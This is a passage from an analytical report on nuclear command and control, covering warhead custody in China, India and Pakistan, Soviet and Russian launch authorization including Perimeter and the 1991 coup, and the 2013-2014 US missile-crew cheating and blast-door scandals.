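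South Africa took separation further than most countries by keeping its small arsenal disassembled in peacetime. According to Narang, political, military and scientific representatives all had to take part in assembling a weapon. China, India and Pakistan have usually kept finished warheads, or their main components, apart from the delivery systems. All three governments are secretive, so it helps to distinguish official statements from analysts' inferences.

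| Country | Statements by current or former officials | Analysts' accounts and inferences |
|---|---|---|
| China | The Central Military Commission directly commands the nuclear force | Warhead and missile units may receive separate orders; several launch steps need two officers |
| India | The prime minister alone authorizes use; one military command controls all warheads and delivery systems | Civilian agencies used to hold the warheads; the national security adviser may have to confirm an order |
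| Pakistan | Central control is strict; some steps need two people and others three | The military's missile forces don't control warheads in peacetime, but may gain control early in a crisis |

China's missile force has a separate organization to manage warheads. Gregory Kulacki, an analyst quoted by Lewis and Tertrais, says the highest command sends one order to the missiles and another to the warheads. If so, conspirators would need help from both organizations. Lewis and Tertrais also cite research describing codes that verify launch orders and a procedure that automatically aborts a launch if any step fails verification. However, Chinese headquarters rehearse bypassing intermediate commands and sending orders directly to launch units. This would save time in a war but remove people who might notice a mistake.

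India used to divide custody between soldiers and civilians. The military had the missiles and aircraft, while the Department of Atomic Energy and the defense research agency kept the warheads until an order came. According to a 2017 military doctrine, the Strategic Forces Command controls "all of India's nuclear warheads and delivery systems". Taken literally, this means one organization now has both, even if it stores them in different buildings. A thief would still have to reach both buildings, but a disloyal group inside the command would no longer need civilian help. A former head of the command has said that release requires dual authorization at every level, so the two-person rule may now provide some of the protection that divided custody used to provide.

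Pakistan's rules are the most specific and the hardest to piece together. One former official said that three people each hold part of the code that enables a weapon. Another suggested that moving a warhead takes two people and using it takes three. If all three parts are necessary and each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, the code is missing

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143

or 14% of the time, compared with just under 10% for a code split between two people. A government that expects a fast-moving war would therefore want stand-ins for each holder, and every stand-in is another person who could misuse that part.

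Pakistani law also leaves room for giving up central control. In the early 2000s, planners said they had no intention of delegating authority over nuclear weapons. But a 2010 law lets the prime minister, who heads the National Command Authority, delegate powers to two senior military officials, who may pass them on to "any employee". Pakistan could therefore delegate in a crisis without passing a new law, as Narang suspects it would, though the law doesn't show that anyone has yet delegated these powers.

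### When the warhead travels with the missile

Storing warheads apart from missiles is practical only if there is time to bring them together, and newer forces leave less time or none. A submarine can't return to port for its warheads during a war. Logan (2016), in *China's Future SSBN Command and Control Structure*, warned that missile submarines would particularly challenge a country that favors tight central control. Lewis and Tertrais summarize three ways China could divide responsibility. The navy could control both the submarines and their missiles, the land-based missile force could control both, or the navy could run the submarines while the missile force controlled the weapons. The third option would preserve some divided custody, but the warheads would still be at sea with the missiles.

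These patrols have since begun. The Pentagon has reported since 2022 that China keeps a missile submarine at sea almost continuously. India announced in November 2018 that its first missile submarine had completed a deterrence patrol, and it commissioned a second in August 2024. Neither China nor India has said whether a crew could launch without a code from outside. Pakistan first tested a cruise missile for submarines in 2017, but as of 2025 there was no public evidence that it was sending nuclear weapons to sea.

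On land, the Pentagon estimated in December 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. A missile in a silo doesn't necessarily have a warhead, but a force designed to launch on warning needs its warheads already mounted. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which publishes yearly estimates of nuclear arsenals, has said since 2024 that China may keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime.

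India's newer Agni missiles come in canisters, sealed tubes that protect the missile and that a crew can fire it from. Opening the canister to add a warhead would give up much of this convenience, which is a strong reason to seal the warhead inside from the start. The Stockholm institute said in 2025 that India's canister missiles might carry warheads in peacetime once in service. That is an inference from the design, and India hasn't confirmed it.

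If the warhead is already on the missile, the protection has to come from people or codes. In 2019, Lewis and Tertrais listed the United States, Russia, France and Pakistan as the countries known to have PAL-type controls. China and India were not on the list, but they may have such controls without having said so. China reportedly has codes for verifying orders, but those don't necessarily lock the weapons.

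### Comparing the three controls

| Control | What it stops well | How quickly leaders can remove it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code from outside | A whole crew acting without orders | As fast as a message can arrive | Very little |
| Consent spread through a crew | One disloyal officer, and some mistakes | It can stay in place, since everyone needed is on board | Drills and official descriptions |
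| Distance from the warhead | A missile crew acting alone; a nuclear accident at the launch site | Hours or days | Storage sites and convoys, but not the inside of a canister |

Keeping warheads away from missiles is the only one of these controls that also helps with accidents. A missile with no warhead can burn or explode without risking a nuclear detonation, although the warhead store needs its own protection. Narang points out that central storage keeps outsiders away from the weapons but doesn't necessarily stop insiders.

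Storing warheads apart from their missiles is the slowest control to undo, as planners for Britain's Thor missiles found when they considered it. China or Pakistan might reunite them faster today, but their trucks would still have to use roads that an enemy could watch and bomb. The warheads might also be most exposed just after leaving their bunkers.

An outsider is more likely to notice this change than the others. Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, sorts nuclear controls into administrative, physical and technical ones. Satellites can help outsiders observe only the physical kind, such as guarded stores and the vehicles that serve them. A rule that two officers must agree isn't visible in satellite images, and a government has good reasons not to reveal how its locks work.

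Visibility can be useful in peacetime, because a rival that sees warheads in storage has less reason to fear a sudden attack, but it can provoke an attack in a crisis. Gower considers it a major strength of British submarines that the prime minister can raise their readiness without making a crisis worse. But that also means a rival can't tell when the missiles are at several days' notice to fire, and may assume they are ready.

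## Soviet and Russian launch authorization

The Soviet Union also stored warheads apart from its missiles at first, but in the 1960s it stopped doing this for missiles that had to be ready to fire, and it later relied on codes. In the system Russia inherited, political leaders give permission for a launch, and the General Staff, the military's central command body, keeps the codes and sends the order.

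Most of what outsiders know about this system comes from three people. Valery Yarynich was a Soviet officer who worked on the missile forces' command systems. Bruce Blair, the former Minuteman officer, interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the equipment. Pavel Podvig runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces. Their accounts are not independent. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, relies mainly on Blair and Yarynich. Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) cites Yarynich for many steps of the procedure. A claim that all three make may therefore have only one original source.

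### From custodians to blocking codes

During the first decade, crews from the weapons industry stored Soviet bombs as components and assembled them when needed. In 1958 a new branch of the Defense Ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, took over. According to Podvig, its staff kept finished warheads in guarded stores and would take them to missiles or bombers only on orders from the high command. Units authenticated an order by comparing its code with one the General Staff had sent them earlier, but the weapons would have worked without the code.

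The Cuban missile crisis tested this arrangement. *Warsaw Pact* reports that the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Pliev, had no authority to use nuclear weapons or even to release warheads from storage. Officials drafted an order in September 1962 that would have given him some authority, but the defense minister declined to sign it. In October the minister sent two cables forbidding any nuclear use without Moscow's explicit permission. Ships were an exception to the custody rule, because their crews took charge of nuclear torpedoes and missiles once the weapons were on board.

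From the second half of the 1960s, custodians installed warheads on silo missiles and then handed the armed missiles to their launch crews, which ended the separation of warheads from crews on land. Blocking codes, which the General Staff withholds from the crews, came much later, so for some years the crews' obedience must have been the main barrier to an unauthorized launch.

A Soviet official told Podvig that the later command system was designed so that an unauthorized launch would be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Engineers can calculate a probability that small but cannot test it.

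By the end of the Soviet period, electronic locks covered more of the Soviet force than of the American one. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that every Soviet long-range weapon, on land and at sea, had a lock that needed a code from the leadership. American submarine missiles still had no such locks. Soviet missiles also carried explosive charges that could destroy them after an accidental launch, a safeguard the United States used only on test flights.

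American writers mostly questioned whom these locks could stop. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) rejected the widespread belief that the Russian military needed codes from the president to attack. He argued that it already held all the codes it needed, as the American military did. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* makes the same point about Russia. A blocking code can therefore strongly restrict a missile crew without restricting the General Staff at all.

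### From warning to launch

Satellites and radars send their data to an early-warning command center, which passes any alarm to the air defense command post and the General Staff. The alarm indicates the scale of the threat, for example "a single target" or "a massive launch". Officers normally assess it before it goes up the chain of command, but if the threat is large enough, the alarm may reach the top of the chain automatically while they are still checking.

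Automatic transmission can spread a mistake quickly. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program for a visiting Communist Party official without telling his superiors. The program's simulated Chinese attack appeared at every higher command center, including the General Staff's. Podvig reports that an army command center called off the alarm about seven minutes before the projected impact, and nobody started the launch procedure.

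If the General Staff's duty officers think an alarm is valid, they contact the country's leaders over a secure network called Kavkaz. The Cheget, often called the nuclear briefcase, is a portable terminal on this network. A wider system called Kazbek connects everybody involved in commanding the nuclear forces. The leaders use their Chegets to confer and then send permission to the General Staff.

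A Russian president can use the Cheget to send launch permission electronically, whereas an American president using the nuclear football gives an order to an officer. The Cheget does not send anything directly to a missile.

The leaders' first decision is whether to issue what Podvig calls the preliminary command. In peacetime, the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. The preliminary command connects the links so that an order can get through. It doesn't launch anything, so Podvig thinks leaders might issue it fairly readily. Like the early takeoff of American bombers under Positive Control, it lets leaders prepare without committing to an attack, but it also removes a barrier to launch.

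Podvig and Yarynich use the term "preliminary command" differently. In his book, Yarynich divides what Podvig calls the preliminary command into a "permission" and a "direct command". He uses "preliminary command" for an order that raises the alert level.

Published accounts differ most on what must happen before the launch order. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the leader can give the order only after a "missile attack" signal, which requires confirmation by radar. Podvig now argues that the General Staff would normally wait for nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Soviet planners thought they could wait and still retaliate. One of their documents assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

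In a first strike, no enemy attack would set off the signal. According to the 2001 chapter, staff at the central command post would instead have to generate it by hand, on orders from both the head of state and the defense minister. This gives a second official a say in a decision that American procedure leaves to the president alone. The check is limited because the minister may be unwilling to refuse. It also doesn't protect against a false warning, which would set off the signal without the minister's involvement.

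Once the leaders decide to launch, the General Staff sends an order containing an authentication code, the chosen plan and the codes that unblock the weapons. According to an unsigned article, *Nuclear Codes and the Coup*, the Soviet president and defense minister each generated a code, and General Staff computers combined the two into a 12-digit unblocking code. If neither leader's code was any use alone, this was a form of secret sharing. But the article is weak evidence, and its account conflicts with Blair's unless the General Staff also had another set of codes for emergencies.

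People further down the chain of command have sometimes refused to act on a mistaken order. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about 30 missile-force command centers an order to go on combat alert. According to Yarynich, as retold by Podvig, only one obeyed and the others recognized the mistake. This is reassuring about false orders, but a genuine order that looked odd might have met the same disbelief.

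### Who has to agree

The president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a Cheget. Accounts differ on how many of them must use theirs. Those below include Time's 1992 report *Where Is the Football* and testimony by Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division responsible for the president's link. Tsypkin (2004) translates the testimony in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*.

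| Account | Whose consent a launch needs |
|---|---|
| Time | Two sets, normally the president's and the defense minister's; a third set can replace either |
| Boldyrev, in Tsypkin | The president's terminal must be connected |
| Federation of American Scientists | Any one of the three can give permission, and the General Staff can launch without it |
| *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* | The head of state decides; a first strike also needs the defense minister |
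| Podvig | The leaders agree in a conference call, probably with all three on the line; the exact rule is unknown |

Podvig considers it almost certain that a Soviet leader couldn't order a launch alone. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, writes that in practically every nuclear state, the authority appears to rest with the head of state alone. Both could be right if the rule changed when the Soviet Union ended, or if a Russian president has sole legal authority but still needs other people to operate the equipment.

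The two versions would fail in different ways. Under a two-of-three rule, losing one briefcase would not prevent a launch order, but the two military holders could issue one without the president. If Boldyrev was right, nobody could bypass the president through the normal procedure, but cutting one link would disable that procedure.

### August 1991

The plotters who tried to overthrow Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 cut that link while he was on vacation at Foros in Crimea. Three officers were on duty with his Cheget in a guesthouse about 100 meters from his house.

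At 4:32 p.m. on August 18, the crew at Foros lost all communications except a radio telephone to a local exchange. Operators there blamed a breakdown and later stopped answering. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the watch commander that the equipment was supposed to be off, that this would last 24 hours, and that Gorbachev knew. In Moscow, Boldyrev heard the next morning that a rockslide had damaged the cable. He doubted this because he had already learned from the radio that an emergency committee had taken power. That afternoon the crew left Foros and flew the terminal to Moscow with its memory erased.

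The plotters could remove Gorbachev from the procedure without defeating a code because the KGB, the Soviet security service, controlled his telephones and his gate, and the nuclear crew had to coordinate their movements with its guards. The off-duty officers were staying nearby without a radio, television or telephone of their own, and knew nothing about the coup until a border guard gave them a transistor radio.

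Removing Gorbachev didn't automatically give the plotters his role in authorizing a launch. The defense minister and the chief of the General Staff supported the coup and had their own Chegets, but Tsypkin, citing Yarynich, reports that operators in Moscow deactivated them. Vice President Gennady Yanaev, the coup's figurehead, apparently never received one. Blair also learned that the heads of the missile forces, navy and air force had agreed to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He told the Los Angeles Times it was "unsettling" that so much had depended on individual commanders.

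Witnesses disagreed about whether anyone could still have launched. Boldyrev said that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. Yuri Maslyukov, who oversaw the Soviet defense industry, said the General Staff could have retaliated without the president. Both statements could be true if Boldyrev meant the normal procedure and Maslyukov meant a backup. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* concludes from the coup that the owner of the briefcase doesn't necessarily control the weapons. The deactivation of the Chegets supports this, because people in the General Staff decided whose terminals would work.

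Later presidents changed who controls their telephones. Boris Yeltsin broke up the KGB, and Vladimir Putin put government communications under the service that provides his bodyguards and reports directly to him. As of 2004, Tsypkin knew of no changes to the nuclear command system itself.

### The Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, Norway launched a rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It was much bigger than earlier rockets from the same site, and it climbed to about 1,500 kilometers, within view of a Russian early-warning radar. Norway had announced the launch, but the radar's operators probably never received the notice. The radar apparently generated an alarm, and word of the launch reached a command center in Moscow.

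Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his Cheget to talk to military leaders during the incident. Many histories, including Tsypkin's, treat this as fact or describe it as the first time a president activated the briefcase in an emergency. Podvig doubts that it happened. No knowledgeable source without an interest in the story has confirmed it, and he has evidence, including a 2014 message from Blair, that officers may have shown Yeltsin how the terminal worked the day after the incident. Yeltsin had a political reason to look in command, so Podvig's doubts seem reasonable, though he hasn't disproved the story.

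Podvig argues that even if the briefcases were on, the leaders could at most have issued the preliminary command, and no account reports that they did. His argument depends on the General Staff waiting for nuclear explosions before launching. If radar confirmation was enough, as the 2001 chapter suggests, the procedure left less room for error, because the mistaken alarm came from a radar.

The incident therefore shows that an ordinary failure to pass on a notice could start the warning process, but not how the leaders would have behaved in a conference call or whether the codes would have worked.

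### Perimeter

If leaders wait for explosions before ordering a response, the first ones might kill everyone who can order it. Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, is meant to transmit a launch order after such an attack. Its command rockets fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the order and the codes. Silo missiles can then launch without any action by their crews.

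On November 13, 1984, the Soviet Union fired two missiles 40 minutes apart in a test that American intelligence saw but did not at first understand. Blair later learned that the first missile was a command rocket and that it had relayed a launch order to the second, in Kazakhstan.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives three conditions for launching without a direct order from the head of state:

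1. The head of state has authorized it in advance, probably when issuing the preliminary command.
2. Equipment confirms that contact with the head of state is lost.
3. Sensors detect nuclear explosions on the country's territory.

If all three conditions hold, a central or reserve command post can launch with its own codes. Podvig adds that, for a reserve post, the General Staff's central command post must also be out of contact. This is a form of pre-delegation, but the surviving crew has the authority only while the conditions last.

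The main dispute is about what that crew does. Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. The 2001 chapter describes an automatic mode as an early plan, in which the system, once activated by a leader, would have launched unless somebody stopped it in time. The planners rejected the plan because they feared they might be unable to stop the system. Podvig, citing Soviet documents, likewise concludes that Perimeter never operated automatically and that somebody in the chain of command would have to assess the situation.

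Podvig's version has better support, and Blair's sources may have been describing the original design. But Podvig acknowledges that no outsider knows how much freedom the crew has. People are certainly involved at the start, when a leader activates the system, and probably at the reserve command post. Launch from the silo may require no human action, whereas an American crew would still have to turn keys unless an aircraft had taken over.

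One argument for Perimeter is that it could keep a leader from launching hastily on an uncertain warning. Without a backup, the leader may feel pressure to launch before being killed. With one, the leader can activate it and wait, then cancel if no missiles arrive. But activating it is also hazardous, because it leaves a system running that can launch without further orders. Blair thought the danger of an accidental launch clearly rose in a crisis. RAND, an American research organization, treats a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear war.

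Simple arithmetic shows what the two sides would have to estimate. Let *a* be the chance that a leader without Perimeter launches on a false warning, *b* the lower chance with Perimeter, and *m* the chance that the system launches by mistake after the leader activates it. Perimeter makes a mistaken launch less likely if

b + (1 − b) × m < a

If *a* is 10% and *b* is 5%, *m* must be below about 5%. But leaders might also activate the system in crises that involve no false warning. If they did this 20 times for every false alarm, *m* would have to be below about 0.24%. These values are only illustrative, and even the Russian government may not know the real ones.

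A single nuclear explosion in Moscow, perhaps from an accident, could also meet two of the conditions at once by triggering the sensors and cutting off the leadership. If a leader had already given advance authorization, the reserve crew's judgment would be the only remaining check on a launch, and the crew would have lost contact with the people best able to explain the explosion.

Perimeter might reassure Soviet leaders even if it was secret, but it could discourage an enemy from trying to kill them only if the enemy knew about it. According to Podvig, Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed activating an automatic mode in a crisis and notifying the other side. The idea didn't win enough support, and Moscow never explained the basics of its launch procedure to Washington.

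### What is known in 2025 and 2026

Recent reporting has revealed more about the people around the Cheget than about the equipment. Russian Life (2025) describes the officers who look after the president's briefcase as colonels and navy captains from a unit called Service K. Militarnyi's *Journalists Expose Secret Service K Guarding Putin’s Nuclear Suitcase* gives a launch sequence so close to the 2001 description that it may come from older books. The article adds that the president would also contact the National Defense Control Center.

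The equipment has probably changed. In 2020 Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today" (The Moscow Times, 2020). The public doesn't know what officials have replaced since then, or whether the upgrades affected Perimeter.

Russia's published policy now leaves more room for a quick launch. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine allowed nuclear use after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack. A 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and other weapons, without specifying that they must be nuclear. Podvig suspects that the basic procedure is unchanged, since the old reasons for waiting still apply, and that the wording may be meant to keep an attacker uncertain. But Russia has the technical ability to launch on warning. If it adopted that as its normal practice, its officers would have only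 minutes to recognize that a rocket like Norway's was not an attack.

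## Discipline failures in the US missile force, 2013 to 2014

Every launch procedure depends on crews following it through thousands of shifts when no launch order comes. In 2013 and 2014, investigators and reporters showed the public in unusual detail how American missile crews behaved on those shifts. The Air Force then had 450 Minuteman III missiles, divided equally among wings at Minot in North Dakota, Malmstrom in Montana and F.E. Warren in Wyoming.

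### Minot and the blast doors

In March 2013 inspectors rated Minot's launch crews "marginal" at operating the launch simulator and answering written questions about procedures. The wing's commander called this the equivalent of a D. The unit still passed overall, and the Air Force publicly described the inspection as a success. Burns (2013) reported in *Citing 'rot' in ranks, Air Force sidelines 17 ICBM officers* that in April the wing took 17 of its 150 launch officers off duty for at least 60 days, more than the Air Force had ever removed at once.

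Lieutenant Colonel Jay Folds, a deputy commander at Minot, told the crews by email that he was finding "rot". He wrote that they accepted violations of weapons safety rules and possible code compromises "all in the name of not inconveniencing yourselves". Some apparently wouldn't challenge or report colleagues who broke rules, although the two-person rule relies on each officer to stop and report the other's wrong acts. Another officer, not one of the 17, faced discipline for deliberately breaking a rule, which could have compromised launch codes.

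The blast door of a launch control center must stay shut while one of the two officers sleeps. According to SpaceWar, an officer at Minot opened it in April for a cook delivering a meal while the other officer napped. In May an officer at Malmstrom left the door open for a repair team. KSL reported that the Malmstrom officer who had been asleep lied about the door at first, then confessed and said her crew commander had encouraged the lie. One officer at Minot admitted breaking the rule many times without anyone noticing.

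The Associated Press' *Air Force nuclear officers left blast door open* reports that officials acknowledged crews had broken the blast door rule many more times without being detected, besides the two cases the Air Force caught. Missile crews stand more than 16,000 day-long shifts a year. If they had broken the rule on 1% of those shifts, there would have been about 160 violations a year, and the Air Force would have caught about 1 in 80.

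In August, Malmstrom failed an inspection because of errors in one exercise. Air Force Global Strike Command's *341st Missile Wing receives unsatisfactory rating in inspection* described the errors as unrelated to the command and control of nuclear weapons. In October the wing passed a repeat inspection with what its commander called a "perfect score", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Wing Aces Nuclear Inspection*.

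That same month the Air Force removed Major General Michael Carey, who commanded all three missile wings, over drunken behavior on an official trip to Russia. The deputy head of Strategic Command lost his post over counterfeit gambling chips. Neither case involved a launch procedure.

### Exam answers by text message

Air Force agents discovered the cheating while investigating illegal drug use by two officers at a base in California. The officers' text messages led the agents to Malmstrom, where they searched launch officers' phones and found answers to the monthly proficiency tests. The Air Force announced the discovery in January 2014, when it had implicated 34 officers. Phone records eventually showed possible cheating from November 2011 to November 2013.

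The number of officers implicated kept changing, so published figures can seem to conflict. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) gives a final count of 100. Investigators couldn't substantiate the allegations against nine of them, and criminal investigators kept another nine cases, eight of them for mishandling classified information. The remaining 82 officers faced discipline from their commanders. The often-quoted figure of 79 comes from the main investigation report, which covered only 88 cases.

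According to Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired*, 71 of the 79 officers with substantiated cases had sent or received answers. Three had asked for answers without getting any, and five had known about the cheating but had not reported it. The 79 were about 40% of Malmstrom's roughly 200 launch officers. One message included a photograph of a classified answer.

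The Air Force removed nine leaders at Malmstrom, including the commander of the operations group and four squadron commanders, for failing to supervise the crews. The wing commander, Colonel Robert Stanley, resigned. None of the ten had taken part in the cheating. Most junior officers received milder penalties. Lowther (2015) reported in *A year later* that 16 received nonjudicial punishment, which meant a reprimand and lost pay without a trial. Most of the others received lesser administrative penalties, and four cases were still pending.

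Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, the head of Global Strike Command, blamed four officers at the center of the network, whom investigators nicknamed "the librarians", and said the cheating would probably never have happened without them. Their role explains how the answers spread, but not why so many people wanted them. According to the Associated Press article *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*, 60.2% of the missile officers surveyed agreed to some extent that squadron leaders knew about improper behavior. The survey came after the scandal broke, which may have affected the responses. But investigators found that instructors at the California training base had led some students to expect help on tests at their first posting.

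The Air Force found no cheating at Minot or F.E. Warren, but the evidence is thin. Investigators had no phone evidence pointing to either base and otherwise relied largely on asking officers, who would have risked their careers by admitting to cheating.

### When passing isn't enough

Launch officers took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The passing score was 90%, but commanders used the results to help decide whom to promote, and officers felt they needed 100%. Wilson and Lowther, who had served on the investigation team, both said that nobody had cheated just to pass.

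A simple calculation shows how much harder the unofficial standard was. Suppose an officer answers each question correctly 98% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. A passing score allows three mistakes, so the officer passes 99.7% of tests. The chance of a perfect score is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

and the chance of three perfect scores in a month is

0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 0.16

An honest officer who almost never failed would therefore miss perfect marks in about five months out of six, and would rank below colleagues who shared answers, even those who knew less.

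*Organizational Dysfunction in the US Air Force* (Fujii-Takamoto, 2016) explains why scores mattered so much. A crew that does everything right produces no visible result, so commanders had little besides scores to distinguish good officers from average ones. Simulator training had also become an evaluation, and officers who made mistakes in it could lose their qualification for duty. This gave them a reason to hide their weaknesses instead of working on them.

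Commanders also tried to prevent errors by making more decisions themselves. Wilson described lieutenants and captains calling a senior officer for permission when they should have decided for themselves. The squadrons had very few majors, so junior officers learned mainly from each other. They worked in pairs and were supposed to look after their partners, but they took their tests alone. Some may have seen sharing answers as teamwork.

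The job also had low status. Lowther reports that crews drove up to three hours to work, some in trucks with more than 200,000 miles on them, and that commanders had put off some repairs for a decade. None of the trainees in one group of 15 wanted to be a missile officer. Officers who did well could become instructors, which cut their launch duty from eight shifts a month to two, whereas bomber pilots have to log hundreds of hours in the air to advance.

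Around the same time, the Navy found cheating among experienced sailors on the staff of its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina. The exam was part of a qualification they needed for promotion to chief petty officer. The sailors had different commanders and a different job, so the case supports the view that the career stakes of the exams encouraged cheating. It doesn't show how often such exams lead to cheating, because nobody counted the units where people took them honestly.

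### The 2007 flight

In August 2007, a B-52 mistakenly carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot to Louisiana, and the response to that failure contributed to the later pressure on missile crews. Kristensen reports in *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear* that staff had changed inspection and bookkeeping procedures without authorization, had not updated tracking documents and had skipped required inspections. Nuclear and conventional weapons were stored in the same bunker. The Air Force took nearly 36 hours to realize that the warheads were missing.

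Any one of several crews would have discovered the warheads by properly inspecting the missiles, but both the ground staff and the flight crew believed the missiles were unarmed. People may check less carefully when they assume somebody else has already checked, as Sagan warned about redundant guards.

In March 2008 the military discovered that it had also shipped nuclear weapon parts to Taiwan by mistake. Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's top civilian and its top general. The Air Force created Global Strike Command in 2009 and toughened its nuclear inspections.

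The missile wings didn't have enough people to absorb the extra work. Michael Morgan, a former wing commander, told Lowther that staffing was already stretched when the Air Force began "exceptionally difficult inspections" and published the results. By early 2011 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had recommended fewer inspections. But in 2013 the missile wing at Minot went through 32 inspections and similar exercises, which took more than 100 days.

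More inspections were a reasonable response to the 2007 flight, where people had skipped checks and nobody had noticed, but they were a poor way to deal with officers who were afraid to admit mistakes. Each inspection put more pressure on those officers to appear perfect.

### What the incident lists count

In his 2015 reply to the Air Force, Blair cited a list of nuclear weapon incidents from 2009 to 2013 that the service had released under freedom of information law. The list contains nearly 1,500 incidents, or about 300 a year. They include mechanical failures, security lapses and violations of safety rules, some of them intentional. All fall under Dull Sword, the Pentagon's code word for the least serious nuclear weapon incidents.

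| Code word | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Dull Sword | An event or deficiency that isn't an accident |
| Bent Spear | A significant incident, such as serious damage to a weapon, that falls short of an accident |
| Broken Arrow | An accident that doesn't create a risk of nuclear war |
| Empty Quiver | The seizure, theft or loss of a weapon |
| NukeFlash | An accidental or unauthorized launch that could create a risk of war |

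The total number of Dull Swords is a poor measure of danger because the category can include both faulty handling equipment and deliberate safety violations. A rising count could mean that units are making more mistakes or that they are reporting them more honestly.

Earlier records make it hard to identify a trend. In 2007 Air Combat Command, which then ran the nuclear bombers, gave Kristensen a list of 237 Dull Swords since 2001, but another Air Force database held only 78. Until 2005 the Air Force deleted these records once the problem was fixed, or after two years.

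The 2007 list also included no Bent Spears, although the flight from Minot seems to fit the definition. An officer told Kristensen off the record that the Air Force hadn't known what to call it. Exam cheating doesn't clearly fit any of the categories, because no weapon was involved. So a unit could have serious problems and still have a clean incident list.

### Two reviews and what followed

In February 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces. Madelyn Creedon, a Pentagon official, and Rear Admiral Peter Fanta led the internal one. Two retired officers, General Larry Welch and Admiral John Harvey, led the independent one. Both reviews concluded that the nuclear deterrent was safe, secure and effective.

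Welch and Harvey also found that people in the nuclear forces had no spare capacity left. They wrote, "Micro-perfection generates macro-risk to the mission" (Department of Defense, 2014). They meant that commanders who tried to eliminate every trivial error used up time and attention that crews needed for important tasks.

The Personnel Reliability Program screens people for nuclear work. Units were suspending people for a broken finger or a routine eye appointment, often going beyond what Pentagon rules required. Some conscientious people avoided medical care so that they wouldn't let their teams down, which could hide the health problems the program was meant to reveal. The program also concentrated on medical records, although commanders worried more about stress from work, family and money.

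The Air Force shifted $160 million to the missile force and added 1,102 positions across Global Strike Command. It bought new trucks and replaced some tools that were 40 years old. CBRNE Central reported that the wider program for the nuclear forces would cost several billion dollars over five years.

In the most relevant reform, the Air Force first made the tests pass/fail, then replaced the monthly ones with an extra simulator session in which crews could make mistakes without losing their qualification. Officers would also spend three years on launch duty, then three as instructors or evaluators, so that instructors would have more experience.

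By early 2015 the Air Force had carried out or started 98% of the recommendations from a program in which junior staff interviewed their peers, according to Lowther. This figure doesn't measure whether officers had become more honest. Federal auditors later found that the services were tracking the recommendations but still looking for ways to measure their effect. Congress was still receiving audits of the follow-up in 2021, including GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021).

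Individual lapses have continued. In late 2020 a captain in one of Malmstrom's missile squadrons lost pay for being drunk on duty, according to the 341st Missile Wing's *Military Justice Summary* (2021). In November 2024 the Air Force fired the commander of the base's missile maintenance group after an investigation (*Air Force Commander of Nuclear Missile Maintenance at Malmstrom Fired After Investigation*, 2024). Neither case resembles the cheating network. But the lack of public reports of cheating is weak evidence that it has stopped, since the earlier network went unnoticed for about two years and was discovered only through a drug inquiry.

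### Were the weapons ever at risk?

The Air Force said that the problems at Minot, the open blast doors and the cheating had never put the security of the nuclear force at risk. The table shows which safeguards each lapse weakened and which it left in place.

| Lapse | Safeguards weakened | Safeguards still in place |
|---|---|---|
| Open blast door while an officer slept | The physical barrier and the second officer's watch | Other site security, the unlock code held elsewhere and the second crew's vote |
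| Deliberate rule violation at Minot | Possibly the secrecy of launch codes | The second crew's vote; officials reported no compromise |
| Shared exam answers | Proof that officers knew their jobs, and their willingness to report each other | The codes, the votes and the launch equipment |
| 2007 flight | Custody and tracking of the warheads | The weapons' own locks and safety devices |

The Air Force's claim is strongest when applied to unauthorized missile launches. A crew has needed an unlock code from outside to launch its missiles since 1977, when the Air Force officially began letting one officer sleep on duty. An intruder who got through an open blast door and forced the crew to cooperate would still have lacked that code.

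But "never at risk" is too strong, because a safeguard can fail without causing harm. Suppose three independent barriers each stop 99 out of 100 unauthorized attempts. Only 1 attempt in a million gets through all three. If one barrier is missing, 1 in 10,000 gets through. The risk is 100 times higher, but most likely nothing will happen.

The cheating may also have created a common cause of failure. Wilson argued that missile operations don't require perfect individuals because they rely on redundancy, standard procedures and teamwork. But at Malmstrom a few people gave answers to dozens of others, so one wrong answer could have spread to several crews that were supposed to check each other.

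The Air Force's assurances dealt mainly with safety and security, but Minot's poor grade raised a separate concern about how well crews would carry out a genuine order. "Marginal" was still a passing grade, and the simulator results don't show how often a real launch would have failed.

Officials were overconfident about the 2007 flight too. An Air Force general agreed with a senator that the public would have been in no danger even if the bomber had accidentally dropped the weapons. Kristensen pointed out that the Air Force had avoided flying nuclear weapons on combat aircraft for 40 years because it recognized the dangers.

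### What an inspector could look for

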